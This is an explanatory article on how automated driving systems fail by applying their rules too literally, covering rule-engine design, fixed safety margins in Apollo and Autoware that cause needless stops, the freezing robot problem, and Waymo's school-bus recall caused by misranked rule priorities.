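# How self-driving cars go wrong by following their rules literally

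## How does a self-driving car choose an action, and when is the choice too literal?

A self-driving car can steer, accelerate and brake without a human driver, using hardware and software called an automated driving system (ADS). Some companies run these cars as taxis with nobody at the wheel, and others sell cars that drive themselves while a person in the driver's seat keeps watch. Many times a second, a part of the ADS called the planner chooses what the car does next, such as keep going, slow down, stop or steer around a parked van. The planner may follow conditions and priorities written by engineers, a model trained on driving data, or both.

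Engineers can only put into a planner what they can write down or measure. They write "stop while a person is on the crosswalk" and mean "do not run anyone over". The two nearly always require the same action. When they differ, the car may do exactly what its software prescribes and still do something no sensible driver would do. A literal action is one that fits the rule or objective as encoded but defeats its purpose.

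### From sensors to steering

A classical automated driving system (ADS) is a chain of modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual order. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) collect raw data, and a localisation module matches the data against a map to find the car's position. Perception then detects and classifies nearby objects and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts their paths over the next several seconds. Planning works out a path and a speed for the car, and control turns these into steering, throttle and brake commands.

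In this kind of system, each module passes a summary to the next. The planner receives something like a completed form (vehicle, 12 metres ahead, speed zero, lane centre) rather than an image of the street, and any information that doesn't fit the form is lost. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of learned driving systems, describes a related weakness. Engineers may tune perception to score well on detection, although detection scores can have little to do with what the planner needs.

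Planning usually has three levels. A mission planner picks the sequence of lanes to the destination, a behaviour planner picks the manoeuvre, and a local planner computes a smooth trajectory to carry it out. (*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) calls these path, behaviour and motion planning.) A rule about stopping for people on crosswalks belongs to the behaviour planner.

Machine learning was first used in the steps of this chain closest to the sensors. *Autonomy 2.0* (Jain, Del Pero and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the self-driving division of the ride-hailing company Lyft, reported that neural networks had taken over most of perception and were taking over prediction, while planning still relied largely on hand-written rules. Part of the industry believed that rules would be enough for human-level driving once perception became sufficiently accurate. Jain and colleagues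 disagreed, because every rare event and every new city called for more rules and more tuning.

Since then, developers have started using machine learning in the planner too. Tesla released version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software in 2024. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, a single neural network in that version replaced everything between the camera images and the car's controls, including thousands of lines of rule-based code. Developers call this design end-to-end. They typically train the network first to copy recorded human driving (imitation learning) and then by trial and error, using a formula that scores the results (a reward function).

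Few developers rely on the learned part alone, though. In Waymo's driverless taxis, a learned model generates trajectories and a separate onboard layer verifies them, according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer checks each trajectory against hard physical constraints and traffic laws, and is itself partly machine-learned. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which the learned planner proposes candidate actions and a deterministic filter enforces the safety constraints. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, treats the clear rules of the traffic code as "invariants" that its system must always respect, and its planner proposes many possible behaviours, then ranks them. Motional, a robotaxi developer,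 has moved from a rule-based motion planner to a learned one that also generates and ranks options. The strongest recent planners on nuPlan, a widely used research benchmark for planning, combine learning with rule-based selection or refinement, according to *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026).

The leading systems no longer rely on a big book of rules to drive the car, but they still use rules, often to veto a choice rather than to make it. A veto can also be too literal. If a fallen tree blocks the lane and the only way around it crosses a solid line, a filter that enforces the line without exception will reject the sensible path. Neither of Waymo's two posts explains how the company's validation layer handles such a case.

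### Three ways to write a planner by hand

The oldest way for a self-driving car to choose an action is a finite state machine. The car is always in one of a fixed number of states, such as "follow the lane", "approach the stop line", "wait" or "cross", and a defined event moves it from one state to the next. *Decision-Making Technology for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) lists several well-known early cars that worked this way, including Junior, Stanford University's entry in the Urban Challenge, a 2007 competition for driverless cars held by the US defence research agency DARPA. Engineers can read a state machine easily and run it on modest hardware. However, the car can get stuck if the event it needs never happens. For example, if it can leave "wait" only when the intersection counts as clear, it will keep waiting for as long as something prevents that.

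Condition-action rules do not run in a fixed sequence. Each rule has the form IF these conditions hold THEN do this, and the planner checks all the rules against the current scene. Several rules will often apply at once and call for incompatible actions, so the designers also need a priority ranking to decide which rule prevails.

The weighted cost function works with numbers instead. The planner generates many candidate trajectories, gives each a penalty, and picks the cheapest. Jain and colleagues list typical ingredients: acceleration, distance to other vehicles, adherence to traffic rules. In its simplest form the cost of a trajectory is a sum,

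cost = w₁ × discomfort + w₂ × closeness to others + w₃ × rule violations + w₄ × delay,

where the engineers choose the weights w₁ to w₄. When a test drive goes badly, they add a term or change a weight.

A sum like this can still make a car behave rigidly, although it looks more flexible than a rule because any term can in principle outweigh any other. In an invented example, a delivery van blocks the lane, the oncoming lane is empty, and a solid line runs between them. Crossing the line adds a penalty of 100 points, and standing still adds 5 points a second. The planner compares trajectories over the next 8 seconds. Waiting adds 40 points and passing adds at least 100, so the car waits. Eight seconds later it makes the same comparison with the same result, and so on until the van leaves. A person would add up the time already lost, but this formula has no term for it. Neither weight is absurd,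 but the horizon is so short that the penalty for waiting can never exceed the penalty for crossing the line.

### A rule engine, step by step

Commercial planners are mostly secret, so the best way to see how the rules work in practice is to study a published planner. *A Rule-Based Behaviour Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Bouchard, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2024) describes the complete logic of a rule engine that drove a research car at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Bouchard's earlier master's thesis, *Expert System and a Rule Set Development Method for Urban Behaviour Planning* (2020), covers the same project in more detail.

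The engine receives a scene, which is a list of features with values, such as a car speed of 35 km/h or the presence of a stop line. A feature may also be undefined. A preprocessing step uses thresholds to turn continuous quantities into yes-or-no statements, so a measured speed becomes "has low speed: true". Bouchard took these thresholds from trials in simulation and on closed courses.

The manoeuvre layer comes next. Each of its rules pairs a set of conditions, all of which must hold, with a behaviour. A behaviour (h, p) consists of a manoeuvre h and a parameter p, such as the speed to hold or the place to stop. There are seven manoeuvres, here from most to least conservative: emergency stop, stop, yield, decelerate to a halt, pass an obstacle, follow the vehicle ahead, and track a set speed. The engine evaluates the rules in no particular order and collects the behaviours of all those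 whose conditions hold. If F(e) stands for the behaviours collected in scene e, the resolution function keeps

λ(F(e)) = { (h, p) in F(e) : h is at least as conservative as every other h′ in F(e) }.

The engine chooses the most cautious manoeuvre on the list. It does not take into account how many rules favour each manoeuvre or how good their reasons are.

Several behaviours with the same manoeuvre may remain after this step, each with its own parameter. A second, much smaller set of rules, the parameter layer, reconciles their parameters. In Bouchard's example, a car is near an empty crosswalk. One rule outputs "track 50 km/h" because of the speed limit, and another outputs "track 30 km/h" because of the crosswalk. The manoeuvre is the same, so a parameter rule takes the lower speed.

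Bouchard and colleagues illustrate the whole engine with a toy scene. The car approaches an intersection at 35 km/h on a road with a limit of 50. There is a stop line, and a pedestrian is on the crosswalk. The manoeuvre layer has five rules:

| Conditions | Behaviour | Applies in this scene? |
|---|---|---|
| none (always true) | track the speed limit | yes |
| approaching an intersection, crosswalk obstructed | halt at the end of the lane | yes |
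| at an intersection, crosswalk obstructed | halt at the end of the lane | no |
| approaching an intersection, road has a stop line | halt at the stop line | yes |
| at an intersection, road has a stop line | halt at the stop line | no |

The rules produce three behaviours. Halting is more conservative than tracking a speed, so the resolution function drops the speed limit rule and leaves two halts with different stopping places. In the parameter layer, the end-of-lane rule applies only when there is no stop line to consider, so the car decelerates to a halt at the stop line, as a good driver would.

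If the person on the crosswalk is a crossing guard waving the car through, the car still halts. The scene has a feature for "crosswalk obstructed" but none for gestures, so the engine receives the same list as before. At the line, the two "at an intersection" rules then keep the car stopped. If the engineers added a feature for gestures and the rule "IF a guard waves the car on THEN track the speed limit", the resolution function would discard the new behaviour because a halt is also on the list. A permissive rule cannot override a cautious one in an engine that chooses the most cautious manoeuvre, so the engineers would have to narrow the conditions of each cautious rule that applies.

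(Read strictly, the five rules would hold the car at the line for good even with nobody on the crosswalk, since the last one never stops applying. The toy example leaves out everything that does not bear on the scene. A working rule set has to narrow that rule, for instance so that it lapses once the car has made a full stop and has precedence.)

If no rule applies, the engine falls back on an emergency stop. Bouchard defends this default as the safest available and as less work for the engineers, who need only describe the situations in which the car may proceed. But in that car, the emergency stop also sounded a signal telling a safety driver to take over, and the default was reasonable because that driver could end the stop. A driverless car has nobody to answer the signal, and the stopped state it seeks after a fault, called its minimal risk condition, can be dangerous to remain in.

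### Where the rules came from, and how they drove

An algorithm helped write the rules. Experts described 683 scenes and labelled each with the right behaviour, and the algorithm added conditions to rules until the engine reproduced every label. This gave 330 manoeuvre rules and 16 parameter rules. Of the manoeuvre rules, 111 ordered an emergency stop, although 63 of those only checked that the incoming data made sense. (The thesis counts 75 rules for the road test, probably because one rule there can hold several alternative sets of conditions, which the later paper splits into separate rules.) When the car misbehaved, the experts picked out the scene, removed the irrelevant details, labelled it and ran the algorithm again. Exceptions therefore tend to enter the rule set after somebody has seen the car go wrong without them.

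The research car then drove 110 km in autonomous mode on public roads, mostly two-lane commercial streets with many parked vehicles. The drive included 84 left turns without a protecting signal. The safety driver intervened 58 times, on average about every 1.9 km and more than five and a half minutes apart. Bouchard and colleagues put the level of autonomy at about 98%, close to the figure for a well-known deep-learning system. They concede that the comparison is not rigorous because the two cars faced different tasks.

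The system's developers attribute about 37 of the 58 interventions (64%) to situations outside the conditions they had built it for. Most of these involved things the system could not detect, such as animals, bicycles, three-wheelers and heavy vehicles. They attribute the other 21 or so (36%) to the cautious design of the driving rules. At some intersections, the tracking software could not tell whether another vehicle was parked or creeping forward. A creeping vehicle might have precedence, so the car waited, and if the other vehicle was parked, the car waited indefinitely.

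The thesis gives a different account of the same 58 interventions. In its introduction, Bouchard writes that none of them came from faulty behaviour planning and blames noisy perception and the short range of the lidar. A later chapter mentions the conservative design, but with perceptual noise as the trigger. The two texts report nearly the same facts but assign blame differently, and either reading is defensible. When the tracker could not establish whether a car was parked, the rules made the self-driving car wait. A human driver who cannot tell looks for someone in the driver's seat, or edges forward and sees what happens. Either better tracking or a rule that allowed for uncertain tracking would have resolved the deadlock.

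This was a university prototype on a modest route, so its intervention rate is weak evidence about the taxis now in service. It is a useful example because outsiders can trace each of its decisions to the rule behind it, which they can rarely do with a commercial car.

### A test for literal actions

To count as a literal action, what the car did has to meet four conditions:

1. The software worked as its designers built it to work.
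2. The action satisfied the rule or objective as encoded.
3. The action defeated the purpose of that rule or objective.
4. An attentive driver in the same situation would have acted otherwise.

Bouchard's thesis constructs a clear example of a choice that is too literal. The car is at a busy intersection, and the thesis assumes that it perceives everything perfectly. Another vehicle is turning left and is briefly ahead of the car, pointing roughly towards it. One rule requires an emergency stop for any vehicle that is in front, in the centre and heading towards the car. An emergency stop takes priority over every other action, so the car brakes hard, even though the other vehicle is only completing its turn. The rule is meant to prevent collisions, but a sudden stop in the middle of traffic doesn't help with that. The fix was to add an exception for vehicles inside an intersection.

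A car can also be too literal by driving on when it should not. In an example from Waymo, a vehicle is on fire ahead, but the lanes may be physically clear. A planner that checks only whether there is room to pass would drive past the flames. Waymo uses a vision-language model, which interprets images with the help of knowledge from text, to produce a warning that can make the car turn round or take another route.

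The third condition keeps the term from covering driving that is merely pedantic, which is a less serious fault. The Waterloo car had to stop for three seconds at a stop sign, even with nobody else in sight. Many drivers would have moved on sooner, but the stop is meant to give the driver time to look, and waiting three seconds at an empty crossing serves that purpose with little delay.

Other failures can look to a bystander like a literal action, in which the car follows a rule past the point where it helps. If a sensor misses a cyclist and the car drives at them, the planner acted on wrong information, and the perception system needs fixing. A brake that does not respond is a hardware fault. If engineers let a car exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic, the car is breaking the law because they chose to set the rule aside.

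Real cases often mix these categories. The Waterloo deadlocks combined uncertain tracking with a cautious rule. A stop that starts with a hardware fault can also become a literal action if the software then keeps the car on a railway crossing because its instructions don't cover what to do after stopping. It makes more sense to identify which part of such an event was literal than to put the whole event in one category.

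Some conditions are also easier for an outsider to check than others. Witnesses and video are often enough to check the third and fourth. Checking the first and second requires the logs and design documents, which companies seldom publish, and it is often unclear from their filings whether a behaviour was hand-coded or learned. The second condition is even harder to check with a learned planner, because there may be no explicit rule in the code that the action followed. The outsider then has to work out what the training rewarded and whether the action would have scored well.

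Literal actions have five main causes. The ADS may apply a fixed threshold, such as a distance or waiting time that suits ordinary traffic, in a situation where the number makes no sense. A rule that is sound for the cases its writers had in mind may lack an exception for one they never considered, like the car turning left. Sometimes two rules conflict, and the ADS follows the less important one because their priorities are wrong. The ADS may also put a person, object or situation in the wrong category and then correctly apply the rule for that category, as when it treats the crossing guard as an obstruction. Finally, a learned planner may have a badly chosen training objective, so that the driving that scores best in training is not the driving anyone wanted.

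## Why does a car stop on a road that is open?

A self-driving car must keep a minimum distance from the objects around it, and a rule-based planner often sets that distance as a single fixed number. On a narrow street, keeping that distance can leave less room than the car needs, so the planner treats an empty lane as blocked.

Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, found such a number in Apollo, an open-source ADS from the Chinese technology company Baidu. To decide whether a lane is free, Apollo's planner starts with the lane's left and right edges as the limits of the drivable space. It then adds a safety margin of 0.4 m to the lane-facing side of each stationary object nearby. Where the margin reaches into the lane, the planner moves the limit inwards. If the remaining width is less than the width of the car, which is 2.11 m by default, the planner treats the lane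 as blocked.

Now take a lane 2.7 m wide, about the minimum for a city street, with a cardboard box just outside each edge. The planner calculates

2.7 m − 2 × 0.4 m = 1.9 m,

which is less than 2.11 m. There is nothing in the lane, but it counts as blocked. On a single-lane road the car has no other lane to use, so it stops. The boxes do not move and the calculation takes no account of time, so the answer never changes and the car stops for good.

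A driver in the middle of that lane would have about 30 cm to spare on each side, and most would slow down and carry on. The margin exists to prevent scrapes, and creeping past the boxes hardly risks one, so a car that stops permanently is following the rule literally without serving its purpose. Testing can easily miss this problem because it only appears in lanes narrower than 2.91 m. In a lane 3 m wide, the same boxes would leave 2.2 m and the car would drive on.

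Autoware, another open-source ADS, used a margin of 1.2 m on each side in the version that Wan and colleagues tested. With objects at both edges of the lane, a car 2 m wide would need 4.4 m, but a typical US highway lane is 3.6 m wide. In a simulation, the Autoware car stopped about 10 m before two boxes beside a clear lane and was still there half an hour later. The researchers read the code and confirmed that the car would never have moved. They also manually drove a real car between a box and a bin, along a 3.5 m lane marked in a parking lot, and ran Autoware on the sensor recordings. Autoware detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame.

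### How to test for a needless stop

A simulator can easily detect a collision. A needless stop is harder to detect, because many stops are correct and the program needs some way to tell the difference. Wan and colleagues solved this with planning invariants, which are statements of when a car should keep going. Each has three parts: a driving scenario, conditions on the surrounding objects, and the behaviour that the planner should maintain as long as those conditions hold. For following a lane, the invariant has the form

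(C(x) holds for every object x nearby) → the car does not stop.

Condition C depends on the type of object. A stationary object meets it if its whole outline is more than half the lane's width from the centre of the lane. A pedestrian has to stay off the road and not be heading towards it. Another vehicle has to be following the car or keeping to a different lane. Wan and colleagues based these conditions on common driving norms, such as the instruction in California's driver handbook not to block the normal movement of traffic.

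They wrote invariants for eight scenarios: following a lane on a single-lane road and on a multi-lane road, changing lanes, borrowing the oncoming lane to pass an obstruction, parking, and crossing intersections with a stop sign, with traffic lights or with neither. They then recorded 40 simulated drives. A search program added objects to these drives and moved them, always within the conditions of the invariant. It measured how close the values in the planner's code were to triggering a stop, and kept the closest arrangements for the next round. The planner received the true position of every object, so perception errors could not have caused a stop.

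The program tested three rule-based planners, from Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware. It found nine flaws, seven in both versions of Apollo and two in Autoware. Seven of the nine could stop the car permanently. Another made the car give up a lane change it needed to reach its destination, and the last caused an emergency stop. Wan and colleagues attributed one flaw to a likely programming error and the other eight to overcautious settings or logic. They were looking for security weaknesses, since someone could deliberately place objects beside a road, but bicycles and rubbish also end up there without anyone meaning harm.

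Four of the Apollo flaws show how a reasonable rule can go wrong:

| Rule | Purpose | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| At a stop sign, wait for any vehicle or bicycle that arrived earlier | Take turns in order of arrival | Bicycles parked off the road count as waiting, and never leave |
| Do not change lanes if a vehicle is close by in the target lane | Avoid cutting in | A vehicle following in the car's own lane counts as being in the target lane |
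| Do not overtake a stopped vehicle that has another obstacle ahead of it | Avoid overtaking a traffic queue | An unloading truck with a parked car in front counts as a queue |
| Do not enter a crosswalk if a pedestrian is near the car's path | Protect people who are crossing | A person standing off the road counts as crossing |

The stop sign flaw comes from a threshold that is too large. Apollo counted a bicycle as waiting if it was within 5 m of the centre of a lane, although even a highway lane extends only 1.8 m from its centre. A smaller threshold would help. The queue flaw is harder to fix because the planner misclassifies two parked vehicles as a queue, and their positions alone may not be enough to tell the difference.

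*Spatial Intelligence of a Self-driving Car and Rule-Based Decision Making* (Kikot, 2023) describes the opposite mistake at Sber Automotive Technologies, a developer with about 300 self-driving vehicles. A rule to drive around everything that does not move worked in quiet, closed areas. In dense city traffic, it made the car attempt needless lane changes whenever the vehicle in front stopped. One alternative was to mark all parking spaces on the map and have the car drive around only the vehicles standing in them, but this works only where drivers obey the parking rules. Remote assistance staff would point out any other vehicles it should pass.

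### What later versions and tests show

The planners in the 2022 study are now old. Wan and colleagues confirmed that the Apollo flaws were still present in version 6.0, and Kim, Han and colleagues have since tested version 7.0 in simulation (*SafePlanner*, 2026). They ran 20,635 test cases and found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced to 15 causes. Five causes, responsible for 156 of these behaviours, only ever left the car immobile, while two, responsible for 22, only ever led to a collision. The rest produced a mixture of failures or prevented the car from completing its route or an emergency manoeuvre.

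Before Apollo plans a lane change, it checks that the two lanes are close enough together. The distance between their centres must be less than the lanes' average width plus 0.3 m. On the test road, that limit was 3.8 m and the measured distance was 3.88 m, so the planner rejected the lane change and the car never reached its destination lane.

Another failure involved the virtual wall that Apollo places in a car's path to make it stop at a stop sign. Only the planner's stop-sign mode can remove this wall. In the failed test, the system calculated a new route just after the front of the car had crossed the stop line. The planner then switched to ordinary lane following, which had no instruction to remove the wall, so the car stayed there permanently.

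Apollo also forbids all lane changes near an intersection, so a car can get stuck behind a stationary vehicle there. According to the documentation, the system should find a new route after a long stop, but Kim and colleagues found no such function in the code. Their patches for four of the 15 causes fixed those problems without apparent side effects. Their tests included only one other vehicle, travelling in the same direction, and no objects beside the road, so they do not show whether the 0.4 m margin still blocked narrow lanes in version 7.0.

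In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, the current version of the Autoware driving software, at the University of Michigan and still found needless stops. In one simulated run, the car had a green light for a left turn but stopped in the intersection to let a crossing vehicle go first, even though that vehicle had a red light. The prediction module does not use traffic lights, so it had forecast that the vehicle would drive straight through. The software's manual lists this limitation. In another run, the car adjusted its path in a small roundabout to keep clear of a vehicle that had edged in, and then got stuck. The developers fixed this error after the researchers reported it.

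Cars also stall for reasons unrelated to margins. *Txt2Sce* (2025) reports that Autoware occasionally failed to start even when a valid path was available, and attributes this to poor coordination between planning and control. *Lab2Car* (2024) tested experimental planners on real Motional cars, and a learned planner repeatedly kept the car stationary after it had stopped. Another planner, which searched for a path step by step, did well overall but got stuck at one narrow gap.

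It is much harder to find out why a commercial taxi has stopped. Wan and colleagues cite a video of a Waymo car that got stuck for more than ten minutes because of traffic cones that were not blocking the road. They suspect the planner was at fault, because the display inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, but had no official explanation to check this against.

### Waiting for someone else to go first

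A self-driving car can also get stuck because other drivers, unlike boxes and cones, react to what it does. At a four-way stop, common in the United States, drivers from all directions have to stop and then take turns in order of arrival. In a 2009 test, a Google car could not get through one because it was waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, and they kept inching forward.

Richtel and Dougherty (2015) reported the case in the New York Times, in *Google’s Driverless Cars Run into Problem*. Stevenson, in *Breaking the Law Is Safer When Everyone Else Is Breaking It*, concluded that the car would have got through if Google had programmed it to break the law. That seems too strong, because the law requires each driver to stop and give way in turn but does not generally require everyone to be stationary at the same moment. The car was waiting for that stricter condition, which gave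 the other drivers a reason to keep moving. By 2011, Google's cars edged forward at such intersections to show that they were about to go.

People may also take advantage of a car that always gives way. Waymo's cars once had trouble pulling away from stop signs for this reason, according to reports cited by Wan and colleagues. Claims Journal's *Teaching Self-Driving Cars Quirky Rules of the Road a Challenge* mentions isolated cases of drivers pulling out in front of cars with automatic emergency braking because they knew the cars would stop.

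### The freezing robot problem

Research on robots in crowds offers a more general explanation. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described what they called the freezing robot problem, in which a robot stops because its surroundings are so complex that its planner finds every path forward unsafe. Trautman (2013) gives the full argument in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*.

A typical planner predicts each person's path separately. Since a person's future position is uncertain, it predicts a region where they might be, and this region grows the further ahead the prediction goes. In the simplest model, a person's position has variance σ² now and each time step adds w, so after k steps the variance is σ² + kw. In a dense crowd, these regions soon overlap and cover every way forward.

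Trautman argues that predicting each person's path more accurately would not be enough, even if the predictions were perfect. Suppose a group of people is walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, and the robot has correctly identified the path each of them is on. There is no gap between the paths, so the robot stops or makes a long detour. But the people would probably move apart to let it through. The planner treats their paths as fixed, when they depend partly on what the robot does.

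Trautman's alternative is to predict everyone's path together. If f₁ to fₙ are the paths of the people and f_R is the path of the robot, the planner works with the joint probability

p(f_R, f₁, …, fₙ)

instead of predicting each person's path on its own and then fitting the robot's path around the results. Combinations in which two paths come too close get a low probability. In the likely combinations everyone makes a little room, and the robot follows its own part of such a combination.

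Trautman tested this in a busy university cafeteria, in a study of 488 runs. At densities close to one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner performed about as well as a human operating the robot remotely. A planner that did not expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. It led to sudden evasive manoeuvres, although it had seemed the more cautious choice, and in one run the robot hit a wall while moving out of people's way.

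The same problem can arise when a car has to merge or turn left through oncoming traffic. But the cafeteria results do not show that cars should rely on others as much as the robot did. The robot moved among pedestrians, who can step aside at the last moment, while a driver approaching at 50 km/h has much less chance to correct a mistake.

### A two-second rule and its cost

Kikot tested a simple rule to make a car more assertive. The planner acts as if another vehicle did not exist when the car will reach the point where their paths cross at least two seconds before that vehicle. On a test track, the car had to turn left through dense oncoming traffic in which every fifth vehicle stopped to let it through. The rule improved the car's performance in 30 of 260 cases, or about 12%.

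Kikot warns that the rule could be dangerous if used indiscriminately, and recommends it or something similar only for certain situations. The rule compares when the two vehicles arrive, but the car also needs time to get out of the way. If it brakes for a pedestrian halfway through the turn, an oncoming vehicle that it was ignoring may be heading for its side. At 50 km/h, that vehicle covers about 28 m in two seconds. The planner recalculates several times a second and would detect the change, but by then the car is already in the other vehicle's path.

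The test was also small. Kikot does not report how many of the 260 turns went well without the rule, or how often the rule forced an oncoming vehicle to brake. Without those figures, it is impossible to tell how much risk came with the 30 improvements.

A self-driving car can crash if it relies too much on others giving way. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a car running Autoware.Universe had the right of way in a roundabout and did not respond to aggressive drivers trying to enter until they were already in its path. This led to several crashes. An attentive driver would have seen that the other vehicle was not going to stop.

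### Are wide margins worth the needless stops?

The main argument for wide margins is that a collision can kill someone, whereas a needless stop usually means a delay of a few minutes. Sensors make small errors, and a person beside the road may step into it. Companies are also cautious because one fatal crash can end a business. Wan and colleagues accept much of this. They warn against simply shrinking the margins, because engineers may have tuned the existing values to keep the car safe.

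This argument works best when stopping is safe, and often it is not. The Waymo car stuck near the cones forced other drivers into the oncoming lane. A stopped car can also block an ambulance, or add to the confusion when a power cut has put the traffic lights out. Unexpected braking is also risky. Fortune (2015) reported that in 12 of 16 minor accidents involving Google's cars, a human driver had hit Google's car from behind, possibly because it was driving too cautiously. That is a small sample, with no comparison to how often human-driven cars were hit from behind in the same traffic. But Google considered its cars a little too cautious, and was programming them to creep at stop signs and pause less often.

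The tests of Autoware.Universe also suggest that a cautious car is not necessarily safe. The system passed 6 of 14 tests of basic driving skills, mostly by driving conservatively, and it overreacted to 81% of the vehicles that cut in front of it. Yet it hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of the test cases, and a vehicle straying into its lane from the opposite direction in 71%. Liu and colleagues estimated about one crash every 330 miles over whole simulated trips, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. They did not compare the same system with wide and narrow margins, so the crashes are not evidence that narrower margins would be safer. But the tests show that a car can be too cautious in one situation and not cautious enough in another, and a single setting for caution cannot correct both.

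A better solution may be to let the margin depend on the situation. Wan and colleagues suggest reducing it at low speed, when the car needs less room for error. In an invented example, the margin is 0.2 m plus 0.02 m for every metre per second of speed. At 10 m/s (36 km/h), it is 0.4 m, as in Apollo, and the 2.7 m lane between the two boxes counts as blocked. At 3 m/s (11 km/h), it is 0.26 m. With that margin on each side, 2.18 m remains, so a car 2.11 m wide can drive through slowly. Real margins would also have to account for the car's size and the road's condition, and Wan and colleagues leave designing such a formula to future work.

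Sber used a simpler compromise. Its planner enlarged every obstacle by an extra 25 cm, but only while the obstacle was more than 12 m away. A narrow gap looked too small from a distance, so the car slowed down, which gave its sensors time to measure the gap more accurately. Within 12 m, the extra margin disappeared and the car could drive through if there was enough room. Kikot writes that applying the extra margin at every distance would have been safer, but that the car might have got stuck in places where a human driver could pass.

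## What happens when two rules give different orders?

Each margin in Apollo and Autoware was a single rule with a badly chosen number. A car can also go wrong when two rules, each sensible on its own, call for incompatible actions in the same place. If the planner ranks them in the wrong order, the car follows the less important rule and breaks the other.

Waymo has described such cases in its recall reports. US law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and to carry out a recall. Because Waymo owns its taxis, it can usually do this by sending them new software, without bringing them in. The reports are brief and written by the company whose product failed, but Waymo sometimes explicitly identifies a faulty priority in them, which an outsider would struggle to establish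 from a video.

### A school bus with its stop arm out

While a US school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop-sign arm out, children may be crossing the road, and other drivers must stop and stay stopped. In September 2025, some of Waymo's taxis began driving past these buses while the arm was still out, after first stopping or slowing down.

Waymo's explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its ADS to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. In effect, two rules applied to a taxi waiting at a stopped school bus:

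- Stay put while the lights are flashing or the stop arm is out.
- Do not hold up a priority vehicle.

Sometimes the ADS determined that the taxi might be holding up the school bus or another priority vehicle nearby. The taxi then drove past the bus to clear the way while the bus was still picking up or dropping off children.

An attentive driver would realise that the taxi does not delay the school bus by waiting, because the bus has stopped on purpose and will not leave until the children are clear. Making way for buses is meant to help them get through traffic, and driving past one that is loading children does not help it. If a public bus is stuck behind the taxi, the taxi is in its way, but a driver would let that bus wait too.

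A planner that always preferred the more cautious action would have avoided this mistake. The Waterloo rule engine, for example, would have kept the taxi where it was. But it would also keep a car stopped in front of a fire engine that needs to get through. Engineers therefore have to decide which reasons for moving should override which reasons for stopping, and researchers have developed formal methods for ranking rules like these.

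### Why an old feature suddenly failed

The feature for priority vehicles existed before the problem began. According to Waymo's filing, the taxis started driving off too early only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. That release changed how the ADS predicts what other road users intend to do.

A change in prediction can expose a fault in planning. For example, suppose the planner moves the car out of the way whenever it estimates a more than 50% chance that the car is blocking a priority vehicle. With the old prediction method, the estimate at a stopped school bus is 20%, so the rule does not apply and the car waits. The new method more often predicts that a standing bus is about to pull out, which raises the estimate to 60%. The rule and its ranking haven't changed, but the rule now applies, and because it outranks the rule about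 the stop arm, the car moves.

Waymo has not published what changed in its forecasts or whether the ranking had been wrong all along. It probably had been, since the new prediction method brought out the behaviour, according to the filing, and the remedy changed the priority. A fault like this is hard to catch in testing. Engineers can check a new prediction module against recorded traffic, find that it forecasts better than the old one, and still miss a rule that has never applied before. To catch this one, they would have to run the whole system past a school bus with its stop arm out.

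The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of no collisions and 12 traffic tickets for this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. In the first known case, on 22 September, a taxi slowed to 5 mph and then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed an update that stopped the ADS from ranking "clear the way" above "stay stopped for the school bus". Waymo decided on a formal recall on 2 December, after its safety board had also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. By the time it filed the report on 10 December, every affected car had the new software.

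The lack of collisions is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months. Waymo also pointed out that the sensors and software for avoiding people kept working while a taxi drove past a bus. That reduces the risk, but a bus can hide a child until the child steps into the road, when even a quick reaction may come too late.

### Violations after the fix

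The federal investigation began before the recall, on 17 October 2025, after media reports of a single incident (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025). According to NHTSA's letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a taxi came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus, crossed in front of the bus close to children getting off, turned left around it and drove away past the stop arm. The letter does not give a cause, so this taxi may or may not have been clearing the way for the bus.

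The same letter asked Waymo when a taxi may pass a stopped school bus and whether the automated driving system or remote assistance staff decide. It also asked how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, which is needed to calculate how often the cars make the wrong decision.

Austin's school district recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one of the Austin cases, a taxi stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. These figures cannot be compared directly with Waymo's 12 citations, since a violation does not always lead to a ticket and the 25 violations may have had several causes. Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend its service in school districts. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*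 (2025) reported that the company declined because it considered its recent fixes sufficient.

But the violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, reconstructs one from 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo taxi in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The taxi then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus.

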